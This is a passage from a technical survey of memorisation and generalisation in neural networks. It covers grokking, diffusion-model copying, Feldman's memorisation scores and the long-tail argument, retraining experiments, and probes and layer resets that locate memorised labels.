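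*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) found that networks also grokked when the penalty was on the sum of the parameters' absolute values, and that their Euclidean norm rose even as they generalised. This rules out a falling norm as a general cause of grokking, but it is compatible with an efficiency account that measures efficiency by whatever penalty the training applies.

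In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute the long delay before generalisation to the size of the weights. As the weight norm increases, training loss falls and then stays low, but test loss falls and then rises again. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its training set at once, but generalises only after its weights shrink to the range where test loss is also low. Liu and colleagues used this explanation to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic data.

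*A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (Luo, Gagné and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar geometric description, in which memorising solutions form a shell in parameter space around a core of generalising solutions. The time to cross from the shell to the core depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the strength of the penalty.

*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a memorising network to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too quickly to reach equilibrium. The paper builds on an earlier estimate that generalising solutions take up far more of the parameter space than memorising ones. On this view, the network is slow to generalise because its parameters have almost stopped moving. In a Transformer trained on x² + y modulo 67, the distance the parameters moved in 20 epochs fell about a hundredfold while the network memorised.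 Randomly swapping about 1% of the parameters within each layer made it generalise much sooner. A swap leaves the parameter norm unchanged, so the swaps cannot have helped by directly shrinking the weights.

The effect also occurs outside neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting functions. They also induced it on algorithmic data by adding input dimensions with spurious information. These dimensions resemble the nuisance features of the linear model.

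Most of these accounts are compatible. Efficiency explains which solution a network ends up with under weight decay, but Varma and colleagues leave open why the network learns the rule more slowly than it memorises the training data.

### Model size and the speed of memorising

Song and Ye measured how quickly networks memorise and how quickly they generalise, and used the two speeds to predict which networks grok. They trained two-layer Transformers of many sizes on half of the table for division modulo a prime p.

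To measure how much a network can store, Song and Ye adapted a method from Morris and colleagues (2025), who estimated the capacity of language models by training them on random tokens. Song and Ye used random labels, so no rule could help the network predict them. With V possible labels, guessing uniformly leaves log₂V bits of uncertainty about each one. The method counts all of these bits as stored if the network predicts the label with certainty, and none if it only guesses. A network's capacity is the largest total it can reach, which was about 0.785 bits per parameter.

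For p = 113, the training set has 6,328 equations with about 6.8 bits per label, or 43,300 bits in all. A network needs about 55,000 parameters to store that much. Song and Ye found that networks with well over the required capacity still generalised without any delay, so grokking does not begin as soon as a network is large enough to memorise the training set.

Having enough capacity does not make memorising fast, because the time it takes rises exponentially with f, the share of a network's capacity that the labels would fill. A larger network has a smaller f for the same data, so it memorises much sooner. It also generalises sooner, but the gain is smaller. For ten primes from 97 to 139, Song and Ye fitted these formulas to networks with P parameters:

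- epochs to generalise ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^−0.452 × P^−1.11
- epochs to memorise as many random labels ≈ 2.94 × exp(15.5 f)

For p = 113, the formulas give:

| Parameters | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise | Faster process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 880 | 170 | generalising |
| 200,000 | 210 | 120 | generalising |
| 300,000 | 51 | 79 | memorising |
| 400,000 | 25 | 57 | memorising |

Learning the rule and memorising the table take the same time at about 240,000 parameters. Smaller networks should learn the rule before they could memorise the table, and larger ones should memorise the table first and then grok, learning the rule later.

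Song and Ye compared this prediction with the smallest network that grokked in all ten runs with different random starts. Across the ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, but grokking typically began at a size about 32% below the prediction. This error may arise partly because the time to generalise comes from runs on real equations, where the network may also be memorising. The offset also changed with the training settings, so the method needs recalibrating for each setup.

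The formulas also imply an upper limit on the network sizes at which memorising is faster. In very large networks, the time to memorise levels off at about three epochs while the time to generalise keeps falling, so for p = 113 generalising becomes faster again at about 5 million parameters. Larger primes have larger tables, which take longer to memorise, so the range of sizes narrows. Song and Ye calculated that it disappears at a prime of about 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. For larger primes, no network of any size should grok consistently.

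Song and Ye tested this on larger primes. At 193, 197 and 199, none of the network sizes they tried grokked in all ten runs. At 173, 181 and 191, they found five exceptions. The trend matches the prediction, but the exact limit is uncertain. The same calculation with their other fit for the time to memorise, 12.07 × exp(11.11 f), gives a limit of about 117, although they observed consistent grokking at primes up to 139.

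### When more data slows the rule down

In the grokking experiments, networks learn the rule sooner when they have more data. But in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) found a task where this holds only up to a point. Their Transformers learned the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which aligns two genetic sequences by filling in a table of scores, each computed from neighbouring entries. Given two five-letter sequences, the networks had to produce the whole table of 36 numbers.

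Across training sets of 200 to 100,000 examples, the networks needed the fewest updates to reach 98% accuracy on held-out sequences when the training set was of intermediate size. With larger sets, both training and held-out accuracy took more updates to rise. This slowdown did not occur with three-digit multiplication. Each update used 160 examples regardless of dataset size, and larger datasets still needed fewer passes through the data.

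So and colleagues suggest two reasons, one of which is that individual examples become harder to fit as the dataset grows. They added four random bits to the end of each target, which the network could learn only by memorising. Memorising these bits took longer on larger datasets. On large datasets, the network learned the whole table of scores before the bits.

The other reason is that accidental patterns in a small sample can help a network find the rule. To study this effect, So and colleagues used Rule 90, which updates a row of 0s and 1s. Each cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the starting rows are completely random, one neighbour alone carries no information about the result. In a finite sample, however, it will match the result slightly more or less than half the time. For one cell, the match rate typically differs from half by about 5 percentage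 points with 100 examples and 0.5 with 10,000. These chance correlations are overfitting features, but they give the network something simple to learn first.

To test the idea, So and colleagues trained networks on rows of 20 cells with 13 to 15 ones, which makes single neighbours informative. On large datasets, these networks learned Rule 90 in far fewer training updates, even when tested on completely random rows. In another experiment, with 2,000 examples, networks fitted the training set more slowly after the single-neighbour correlations were removed from the first update of the row. Both changes also altered other properties of the inputs, and the researchers have not measured comparable patterns in the alignment task.

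### Diffusion models: general structure first, copies later

Diffusion models, which generate images, usually learn general structure first. During training, a network learns to predict the noise that has been added to images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. A network that predicted the noise in its training set as well as possible would memorise the training images and generate only copies of them.

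In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) studied when diffusion models begin to copy their training images. They trained networks on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if it was less than a third as far from its nearest training image as from the second nearest. A network with 4 million parameters produced good faces after about 100,000 updates, however many photographs it was trained on. Copying began after about 300 updates per training photograph. By these figures, a network trained on 1,000 photographs generates good new faces between about 100,000 and 300,000 updates. With 10,000 photographs, it continues to do so until about 3 million updates.

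Copying still began later with more data when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole dataset in every update, so that each photograph appeared once per update in every run. This ruled out the explanation that copying begins once the network has seen each photograph a certain number of times. The other runs could not rule it out because each update used at most 512 photographs, so a larger dataset needed more updates to show every photograph equally often.

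Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the shape of the function the network has to learn. Its smooth part is nearly the same for any sample of faces. To copy, the network also has to learn sharp features around individual training images, and neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first. In a simplified model that they could analyse mathematically, the time to learn the sharp part grows in proportion to the number of examples. Above a dataset size that depends on the network, it can no longer represent the sharp part well enough to copy.

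Network size has a different effect here than in Song and Ye's experiments. Doubling a network's width halved both the time it took to produce good faces and the time before it began to copy, so the order of the two did not change, at least between 1 million and 16 million parameters.

### What decides the order

The type of model does not by itself determine which solution training reaches first. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), a diffusion model trained on images of modular addition grokked, meaning that it generalised only well after fitting its training data. It used periodic features like those that Nanda and colleagues found.

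The task affects the timing because only some rules help a network when partly learned. Faces share a rough shape that a network can learn before any details. In modular addition of a and b, knowing only a does not narrow down the answer, since every result remains equally likely. Until a network has begun to combine the two numbers in the right way, it can reduce its training loss only by using chance patterns in the training sample. The form of the input can remove this obstacle. Song and Ye cite a demonstration by Pearce and colleagues in which a network generalised immediately because its input numbers were already arranged on a circle.

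For a given task, network size and dataset size affect how long memorisation and generalisation each take. Memorisation usually takes more updates when there is more data. In modular division, using a larger network can cause memorisation to happen before generalisation instead of after it, because the larger size speeds up memorisation more.

What happens after training reaches its first solution depends on whether the general solution fits the training set completely. The rule for modular addition gets every training example right, so it can replace the memorised answers without lowering accuracy. A general model of faces does not reach the lowest possible training loss, and a correct rule for classifying images does not fit wrong labels. In the latter two cases, only memorising can reduce the training loss further, so a network that has learned to generalise may begin to memorise if training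 continues.

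## Retraining experiments: which examples are memorised, and what that is worth

On many image datasets, networks fit nearly every training example but misclassify a sizeable share of new ones, so they must have memorised some of the training labels. Their outputs do not show which ones. To find out whether a network memorised a particular photograph's label, researchers can remove the photograph from the training set, train again, and check whether the new network still classifies it correctly.

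### Memorisation and influence scores

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this test into a definition. For a training set S and a training example i, the memorisation score is

mem(i) = P(correct on i after training on S) − P(correct on i after training on S without i)

The probabilities are over the randomness in training, such as the starting weights. Suppose 98% of networks classify a photograph of a bobsled correctly when it is in their training set, and 20% do when it is not. The photograph's score is the difference, 0.78, so most of the networks' success comes from having seen it. If the two figures were 98% and 97%, the score would be 0.01, because the networks could learn the label from the other training images.

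The influence of a training example i on a test example j has the same form:

infl(i, j) = P(correct on j after training on S) − P(correct on j after training on S without i)

Suppose 70% of networks classify a particular test image correctly when the bobsled photograph is in their training data, and 45% do when it is removed. The photograph's influence on that test image is then 0.25. An example's memorisation score is its influence on itself.

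In the lookup table for stars and moons, every stored star has a memorisation score of 1, because the table would label it a moon if it were not stored. Every stored moon has a score of 0, because the table labels unfamiliar images as moons anyway. The average is 0.5, which equals the table's generalisation gap of 50 percentage points. Feldman notes that, in general, the mean memorisation score averaged over random training sets equals the expected generalisation gap. Each stored image affects the table's output only for test images that are exact copies of it.

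### The long-tail argument

Work on benign overfitting shows that memorising noise can be harmless. Feldman goes further and argues that a learner may have to memorise to reach the best possible accuracy. He assumes that data have a long tail, meaning that rare kinds of example together make up a large share of the distribution. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many species, viewpoints and backgrounds, and most combinations are rare.

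Take a task with ten classes and 1,000 training images. Common kinds of image make up 80% of the distribution, and the learner always gets them right. The other 20% consists of 200 rare kinds, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The learner can only guess the class of a rare kind until it has stored an example, after which it gets new images of that kind right. In a typical sample, about 74 of the rare kinds appear exactly once and about 74 do not appear at all.

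A learner that stores the labels of the 74 images that are the only ones of their kind will correctly label the 7.4% of new images that belong to those kinds. If it guesses instead, it will get a tenth of them right, and its overall accuracy will be about 6.6 percentage points lower.

Now suppose that 14 of the 74 labels are wrong. The learner has no similar images to compare them with, so it cannot tell which ones. If it stores all 74, it still classifies 6.0% of new images correctly, compared with 0.7% from guessing. If it could identify the wrong labels and guess on those kinds, it would gain only another 0.14 percentage points, so storing the wrong labels does little harm compared with the benefit of storing the correct ones.

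The same goes for oddities so rare that nothing like them will turn up again. Memorising them brings no benefit, but the learner can't distinguish them from useful rare cases. Wrong labels on common kinds of image are different. The learner can infer the right answer from similar images, so memorising the wrong label is unnecessary and can do harm.

Feldman's main theorem gives the cost of not fitting examples that are the only ones of their kind:

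excess error ≥ τ₁ × expected number of such examples that the learner gets wrong

The excess is measured against the best possible learner, and τ₁ is the average probability of a kind that has appeared exactly once. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, where the probability of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. Here τ₁ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. A learner that guesses among ten classes gets nine-tenths of these examples wrong, so its excess error is at least 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points. The lowest possible error is about 15%.

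The theorem gives no reason to memorise when few kinds of example have a probability near 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. It also requires what Feldman calls coupling, meaning that fitting one example improves predictions on others of the same kind. Nearest-neighbour rules plausibly have this property, but a lookup table that needs an exact match does not.

Later theory extends the argument from labels to whole inputs. *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* describes problems in which every sufficiently accurate learner must encode nearly all the information about many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task. This need may shrink with larger training sets, as *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) cites evidence that models trained on more data can eventually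 forget specific examples.

### Training thousands of networks

Estimating every score directly to within about 0.1 would take far too much computation: some 5 million networks for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a method that needs less. They trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so each example was in the training set for about 70% of the networks and left out for the rest. Comparing these two groups of networks gives an estimate of that example's score, and the same networks can be used for every example.

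The experiments used 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100. Each ImageNet image was in about 1,400 training sets and missing from about 600, so the standard error of its memorisation score is at most about 0.024. The scores describe networks trained on 70% of the data. They would probably be somewhat lower for the full dataset, because a network trained without a given image would have more images like it to learn from.

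Images with scores near 0 were typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled, as the long-tail argument predicts. About 32% of ImageNet's training images, or roughly 410,000, had a score of at least 0.3. Retraining without them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 when the same number were removed at random. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most randomly chosen images are easy and add little.

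They also looked for individual training images that helped with individual test images. They counted a pair if both images had the same label, the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and its influence on the test image was at least 0.15.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
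| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of the test images in the table depended strongly on just one training image, as in Feldman's argument. In most pairs, the training and test images looked alike.

On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang then removed all the training images that appeared in these pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 paired test images it fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. Almost all the benefit of memorising these training images was therefore on the similar test images paired with them. But the researchers had chosen the training images for their influence on this test set, so removing them would probably reduce accuracy less on a new one.

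### Why retraining only the last layer fails

One ImageNet network took about 50 hours to train on eight GPUs, so Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut on CIFAR-100. They trained one network on the full training set, froze all but its last layer, and retrained that layer on random 70% subsets. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 images with a memorisation score of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks.

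The shortcut fails because the lower layers have already learned from every image, including those left out when the last layer is retrained. They place a memorised image close to others of its class, so a new last layer classifies it correctly without being trained on it. Test accuracy is further evidence that the left-out images still influenced the result. With retrained last layers it was 75.8%, about the same as for the network trained on all the data, whereas whole networks trained on 70% of the data reached only 72.3%.

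*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) reports a similar problem in a Transformer that translates German into English. It uses influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining, based on the slope and curvature of the loss. The researchers shuffled the translations of some training sentences and tried to find the altered examples by estimating each example's influence on itself. This worked much worse with only the last three layers of the decoder, the part that writes the translation, than with the whole network. But in an image model that they had only fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the top layers worked slightly better than the whole network.

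### How much the benefit depends on the data

The benefit of memorisation on ImageNet is modest. Removing almost a third of the training set, chosen for high memorisation scores, lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points more than removing a random third. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* also found that removing the ImageNet images with the lowest self-influence reduced accuracy more than removing those with the highest.

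That result is compatible with Feldman and Zhang's, because they compared memorised images with random ones, not with the least memorised. A typical image has a low score because similar images can replace it, but removing many typical images also removes those similar images. The two results are also based on different scores. In their review *SoK*, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) recommend retraining over influence functions where it is feasible, because influence functions rest on assumptions that deep networks violate and often give poor estimates of the effect of removing an example.

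MNIST has little variety and thousands of examples of each digit, so it contains few rare kinds to memorise, and the experiment found only 35 pairs. In very noisy data, most of the hard examples may be worthless. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* tested this on 100 million pairs of German and English sentences collected from the web. Training on all of them gave a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) of 17.8, while training on only the 10% with the lowest self-influence gave 30.8. Training on only the lowest 1% gave 19.6, probably because those sentences were too simple for the model to learn much from.

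Some of the benefit of memorisation on image datasets comes from near-duplicates. Feldman and Zhang found that when a training image had an influence above 0.4 on a test image, the two were almost always near-copies or came from the same series of photographs. More than 80% of the influences they found were below 0.4, and those pairs usually looked similar but came from different series. Becker and colleagues repeated their experiment on ciFAIR-100, which replaces CIFAR-100's many duplicated test images with new ones, and their penalty on memorisation did less harm. Part of the apparent value of memorisation on CIFAR-100 therefore comes from how its creators collected the images.

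### Replications on text and unlabelled images

In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) repeated the removal experiment on text, using influence functions to score the examples for memorisation. On a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, removing the 30% with the highest scores lowered test accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. They found the same pattern in two other language tasks and on CIFAR-10.

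The dataset's phrase labels also made it possible to measure how unusual the memorised sentences were. On average, 36% of the phrases in the most memorised negative sentences were positive, compared with 23% in all negative sentences. In one such sentence, the reviewer praised a film's "tremendous promise" before condemning it.

*Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) extends the result to networks that first learn from images without labels. Removing the most memorised images from this first stage hurt later classification and depth estimation more than removing random ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) tested networks that add handwritten digits, with the digit 9 made rare. Images containing a 9 had high memorisation scores on average, though the scores varied widely.

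### Removing an example or preventing its memorisation

Removal experiments can overstate how useful memorising is. An unusual photograph of a dog may also help a network learn what dogs have in common, and removing it takes away that contribution along with the memorised label. A more direct test keeps all the examples in the training set but makes them harder to memorise.

Becker and colleagues used a penalty that does this, and it raised accuracy on the full ImageNet dataset, even though removing memorised images lowers accuracy. Both results can be true if memorised images also help the model learn features that other images share, or if the penalty left much of the useful memorisation in place.

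Results from the same method on long-tailed data support Feldman's argument. Becker and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training images. With the penalty, the networks failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 training images. But the penalty was ten times as strong as the one that worked best on the full dataset, so a weaker one might have done less damage. When they instead mislabelled 10% of ImageNet's training images, the penalty reduced how well the networks fit the wrong labels and substantially improved test accuracy.

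Differentially private training gives similar but less direct evidence. It limits how much any one example can change the trained model, which also limits memorisation. Feldman cites an experiment in which private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Private training also adds noise, so reduced memorisation may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. *Datamodels* (2022) notes that the drop also differs between subgroups. Feldman's theory predicts that rare groups should lose the most accuracy, because a learner has few other examples to infer their labels from.

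### Disputes over the score

Becker and colleagues argue that Feldman's score measures generalisation rather than memorisation, because it depends on how well the rest of the training set predicts an example. If a training set contains two nearly identical images unlike any others, a network may store both, yet each will have a low score because a network trained without it can still predict it from the other.

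They compared Feldman's score with their own measure, how often an extra layer can recover an image's random label from the network's features. Across CIFAR-100 images, the correlation was only 0.08. The random-label test shows whether the features identify an individual image, while Feldman's score shows whether the network had to be trained on that image to label it correctly.

Other ways of ranking examples are also poor substitutes for the score. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) compared the score on CIFAR-100 with three other measures of an example's importance, including how often a network forgets the example during training. None of the three correlated with the score.

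### Memorising is not the same as overfitting

Usynin and colleagues conclude that memorisation and overfitting are distinct, and consider defining memorisation by the generalisation gap outdated. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also cites evidence that overfitting does not cause memorisation. Whether the two are distinct depends on what overfitting means. If it means a large generalisation gap, they are closely linked, because the mean memorisation score equals the expected gap. If it means a higher population error than the learner could otherwise have reached, memorisation can reduce overfitting.

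In the ten-class example with no wrong labels, a learner that guesses on every rare kind is right on about 82% of both training images and new ones. One that stores every label is right on 100% of training images and about 93.4% of new ones. Storing the labels widens the gap between training and new accuracy from zero to 6.6 points, but it lowers the population error from 18% to 6.6%.

A memorised example can therefore involve either kind of feature. If a network stores one photograph of a rare bird and then recognises others like it, resemblance to that photograph is a generalising feature, but it would be an overfitting feature if the photograph were mislabelled. The memorisation score can be equally high in both cases, so distinguishing them requires measuring the example's influence on new images. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) describes how memorising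 correctly labelled examples can also do harm when they are exceptions to a spurious correlation.

If each of the 410,000 ImageNet training images with a memorisation score of at least 0.3 represented a different kind of image, and each kind had a probability of 1 in 1.28 million, the 50,000 test images would include roughly 16,000 of those kinds. Feldman and Zhang found about a tenth as many pairs (1,641) in which a memorised training image had an influence of at least 0.15 on a test image. This suggests that most memorised images either represent even rarer kinds, have labels that don't help on new images, or help too little to reach that threshold.

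## Measurements inside trained networks

A network that has memorised wrong labels does badly on new images. It may have no features that generalise, or its hidden layers may contain some while its outputs depend on something else. Test accuracy can be equally low in both cases, so researchers look at the network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input.

The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that takes one hidden layer's activations as input. Researchers fit the probe on training images and measure its accuracy on new ones, leaving the network unchanged. If the probe does well, the layer contains information about the class that a simple classifier can use, though the network's later layers may not use it.

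### A probe based on angles

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, probed fully connected networks, small convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18 (an 18-layer network with connections that skip layers). They used eight combinations of network and dataset, drawing on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They varied label corruption from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. At 80% corruption, each label had an 80% chance of being replaced by a random draw from all the classes, so about 72% of labels were wrong in a ten-class dataset. They trained each network without dropout or early stopping until it fitted at least 99% of the training labels, including the corrupted ones, or reached 500 epochs.

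Their probe, the minimum-angle subspace classifier, treats each layer separately:

1. For each class, it collects the layer's activations on all training images with that label, right or wrong, and adds the negative of each one so that the data are centred on zero.
2. It finds the directions in which these activations vary most and keeps enough of them to account for 99% of the variance. These directions span the subspace for that class.
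3. For a new image, it projects the activation vector h onto each subspace and picks the class with the smallest angle between h and its projection.

If p₁, …, p_k are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace for class c, the angle satisfies

cos²θ_c = [(h · p₁)² + … + (h · p_k)²] / ‖h‖²

The probe therefore picks the class whose subspace contains the largest share of the activation's squared length. If the "cat" subspace contains 70% of it and the "dog" subspace 60%, the angles between the activation and the two subspaces are 33° and 39°, and the probe picks "cat".

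The probe uses the same corrupted labels as the network, so better labels cannot explain any advantage it has on new images. The table compares the network's own test accuracy with that of the probe on its best layer, for five of the eight combinations:

| Network and dataset | Network, 20% corruption | Probe, 20% corruption | Network, 80% corruption | Probe, 80% corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
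| Fully connected, MNIST | 87.4% | 96.9% | 32.1% | 83.4% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 77.7% | 83.6% | 25.6% | 73.9% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 60.5% | 61.9% | 18.3% | 29.3% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 28.4% | 38.0% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 67.4% | 67.1% | 20.0% | 43.9% |

In every network trained with 20% to 80% corruption except ResNet-18 at 20%, at least one layer's probe beat the network. Ketha and Ramaswamy's main table reports relative gains, which can make small differences look large. At 80% corruption, the gain is 160% for the fully connected network on MNIST and 45% for AlexNet on CIFAR-100, but AlexNet's 45% is only 1.5 percentage points.

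A probe can also recover the true classes of images whose wrong labels the network has memorised. On MNIST with 40% corruption, a probe on a middle layer of the fully connected network gave the true class of over 90% of the training images, although about 36% had wrong labels. By contrast, the best probe on AlexNet, trained on CIFAR-100 with 20% corruption, corrected only 0.15% of the wrong training labels, but it was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the network on new images. The same activations could therefore support both recall of memorised labels and more accurate predictions on new images.

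### What an untrained network already provides

Not all of these gains come from learned features. When Ketha and Ramaswamy applied the probe to networks with random weights, its accuracy was well above chance and, except at low corruption, higher than the trained networks' own test accuracy.

They say the reasons for the probe's success are still largely unclear. Part of the explanation may be that random errors partly cancel when a probe summarises many examples. At 80% corruption in a balanced ten-class dataset, 28% of the images labelled "3" really are 3s, and only 8% belong to each of the other classes. Because 3s are still the most common class, a broad summary of these images can resemble a 3 even if the features are random functions of the pixels.

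The fairer comparison is therefore between probes on trained and untrained networks. Probes usually did better on the trained network's best layer, which suggests that training on corrupted labels did add useful features. But on MNIST at 80% corruption, the probe did better on the untrained fully connected network, so the 51-point advantage over the trained network's own outputs is not evidence that training produced better features.

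Ketha and Ramaswamy also built the subspaces from the true labels after training. On the fully connected MNIST network with 100% corruption, this probe reached 95% accuracy on test images, although the network performed at chance. The true labels give the probe information that the network never had, so the result shows that the layer keeps the classes apart, not that the network learned to recognise them. However, with true labels, at least one layer of every trained network did better than its untrained counterpart.

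### How probe accuracy changes during training

*On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026) followed the probes through training. For most networks trained on partly corrupted labels, the probe's test accuracy and the network's rose together and peaked early. The network's accuracy then fell sharply as the network fitted the wrong labels. Probe accuracy on the best layers usually fell less and levelled off higher. This suggests that many of the generalising features learned early in training survive the later memorisation.

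ResNet-18 does not fit this account. Probe accuracy on the network's earliest measured layer hardly changed during training, and on the next layer it rose only slightly. At high corruption, probes on some early layers beat the network's best early-stopping accuracy before training had begun. Ketha and Ramaswamy suggest that this may be partly because these layers are large, with 16,384 activations each.

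The results also depend on the choice of probe. When the probe was logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, its accuracy often declined along with the network's. Ketha and Ramaswamy suspect this is because the probe, like the network, is trained to fit the corrupted labels. A low probe score therefore does not prove that a layer lacks the information, since another probe might extract it.

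### Editing the last layer

The angle-based probe uses squares of the activations, which a network's final layer cannot compute. Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore designed a linear probe with one vector v_c per class. This vector is the main direction of variation among the activations for that class, with the sign chosen so that it points towards their mean. The probe picks the class with the largest v_c · h.

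A network's final layer computes a score w_c · h + b_c for each class. Replacing each w_c with v_c and setting every b_c to zero makes the network give the same answers as the probe on its last hidden layer. Late in training, this edit raised test accuracy in most of the networks without any retraining. In some of them, accuracy on the partly corrupted training labels fell to roughly the share that were correct, as one would expect if the network had stopped reproducing the wrong ones.

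The edit is an intervention, so it supports a stronger conclusion than the probe does. It leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so the old final weights must have caused part of the error. But the edit cannot recover everything the probes find. For ResNet-18, none of the probes on later layers beat the network, and the edit lowered the network's accuracy at low levels of label corruption. When Ketha and Ramaswamy edited networks at epoch 40 and then resumed training on the corrupted labels, the improvement often faded.

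Evidence that information could improve a network's answers does not show that the network already uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to remove the information and see whether the answers change. Nanda and colleagues did this by deleting individual frequencies from a network that had learned modular addition.

### Which layers store memorised examples

Several studies place memorisation in the later layers. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, trained networks on partly shuffled labels and measured how easily a linear boundary could separate the classes at each layer. Most of their reported results are for VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-100. When its test accuracy peaked, the network grouped even mislabelled images by their true classes. By the end of training, the later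 layers had regrouped these images by their wrong labels, while the early layers had hardly changed.

They then reset one layer at a time to its weights from an earlier epoch. With only the last convolutional layer reset, the network was more than 90% as accurate as the best one found by early stopping. As with the weight edit, the rest of the network had kept much of the ability to generalise.

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) dispute that memorisation happens in the later layers. They gave 10% of the training images wrong labels, then reset individual layers of the trained network and checked whether it still reproduced those labels. Resetting the final layers made little difference, and the layers that mattered most varied with the network and the dataset.

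They then reset one layer to its initial random weights, froze the others and retrained that layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to reproduce those labels. For the same reason, Feldman and Zhang could not measure memorisation by retraining only the last layer. If the network does not reproduce the wrong labels, the result is inconclusive, because the layer may have been essential or retraining may have found a different solution.

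A network can improve on new images without forgetting the wrong labels it was trained on, so the two groups' results are less contradictory than they look. The groups also used different architectures and datasets.

Probes alone can mislead about where memorisation happens. Maini and colleagues cite Baldock and colleagues, who found that a nearest-neighbour probe could predict the labels of mislabelled images only from the last few layers. This result shows where the labels become easy to read, but earlier layers may do much of the processing that separates those images from others of their class.

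Becker and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained extra layers, called random-label prediction heads, to predict a random label for each image from a network's activations. They placed a head after each of the 12 blocks of an ImageNet network. Accuracy was close to zero after the first block and high in the later ones. The first block's activations still contain plenty of detail about each image, so the increase reflects how easily a simple layer can use that detail, not how much of it is there.

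Becker and colleagues intervened by penalising successful predictions, and checked that the penalty improves test accuracy by reducing memorisation. When they reshuffled the random labels every epoch, so that no head could learn them, the penalty no longer improved test accuracy. Applying the penalty only at the last block moved information about the true class to earlier blocks, along with the memorised detail. Applying it at every block suppressed the random labels throughout but did not improve test accuracy, perhaps because early layers need some details of individual images.

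### Memorisation in a few units

Maini and colleagues also looked for memorisation in individual units. For each image, they switched off the most influential channels of a convolutional network one at a time until the network's answer changed. (A channel is the set of units that apply the same filter across an image.) On CIFAR-10, this took about 5 channels for a mislabelled image and 16 for a correctly labelled one. The channels were spread over several layers, in much the same pattern for both kinds of image. Switching off the channels for a mislabelled image also did less damage to the network's answers on other images.

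They then trained networks in a way that confined memorisation to chosen units. Some units were always active, while others were active only for particular training images. At test time, they switched off all the image-specific units:

| Dataset | Wrong labels reproduced, before | Wrong labels reproduced, after | Test accuracy, before | Test accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 3.1% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
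| MNIST | 100% | 0.1% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% | 1.4% | 89.5% | 89.6% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on correctly labelled training images also fell, from 99.9% to 90.8%. Most of the images the network no longer classified correctly were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled in the original dataset. The network had therefore used the image-specific units mainly for examples it could not fit with shared features. However, these networks were trained to keep image-specific units separate from shared features, and ordinary networks may mix them more.

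### Single examples as features

In the corrupted-label experiments, networks could learn shared features from the correctly labelled images. With very few training examples, a network may never learn such features. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, shows this in a model small enough to draw.

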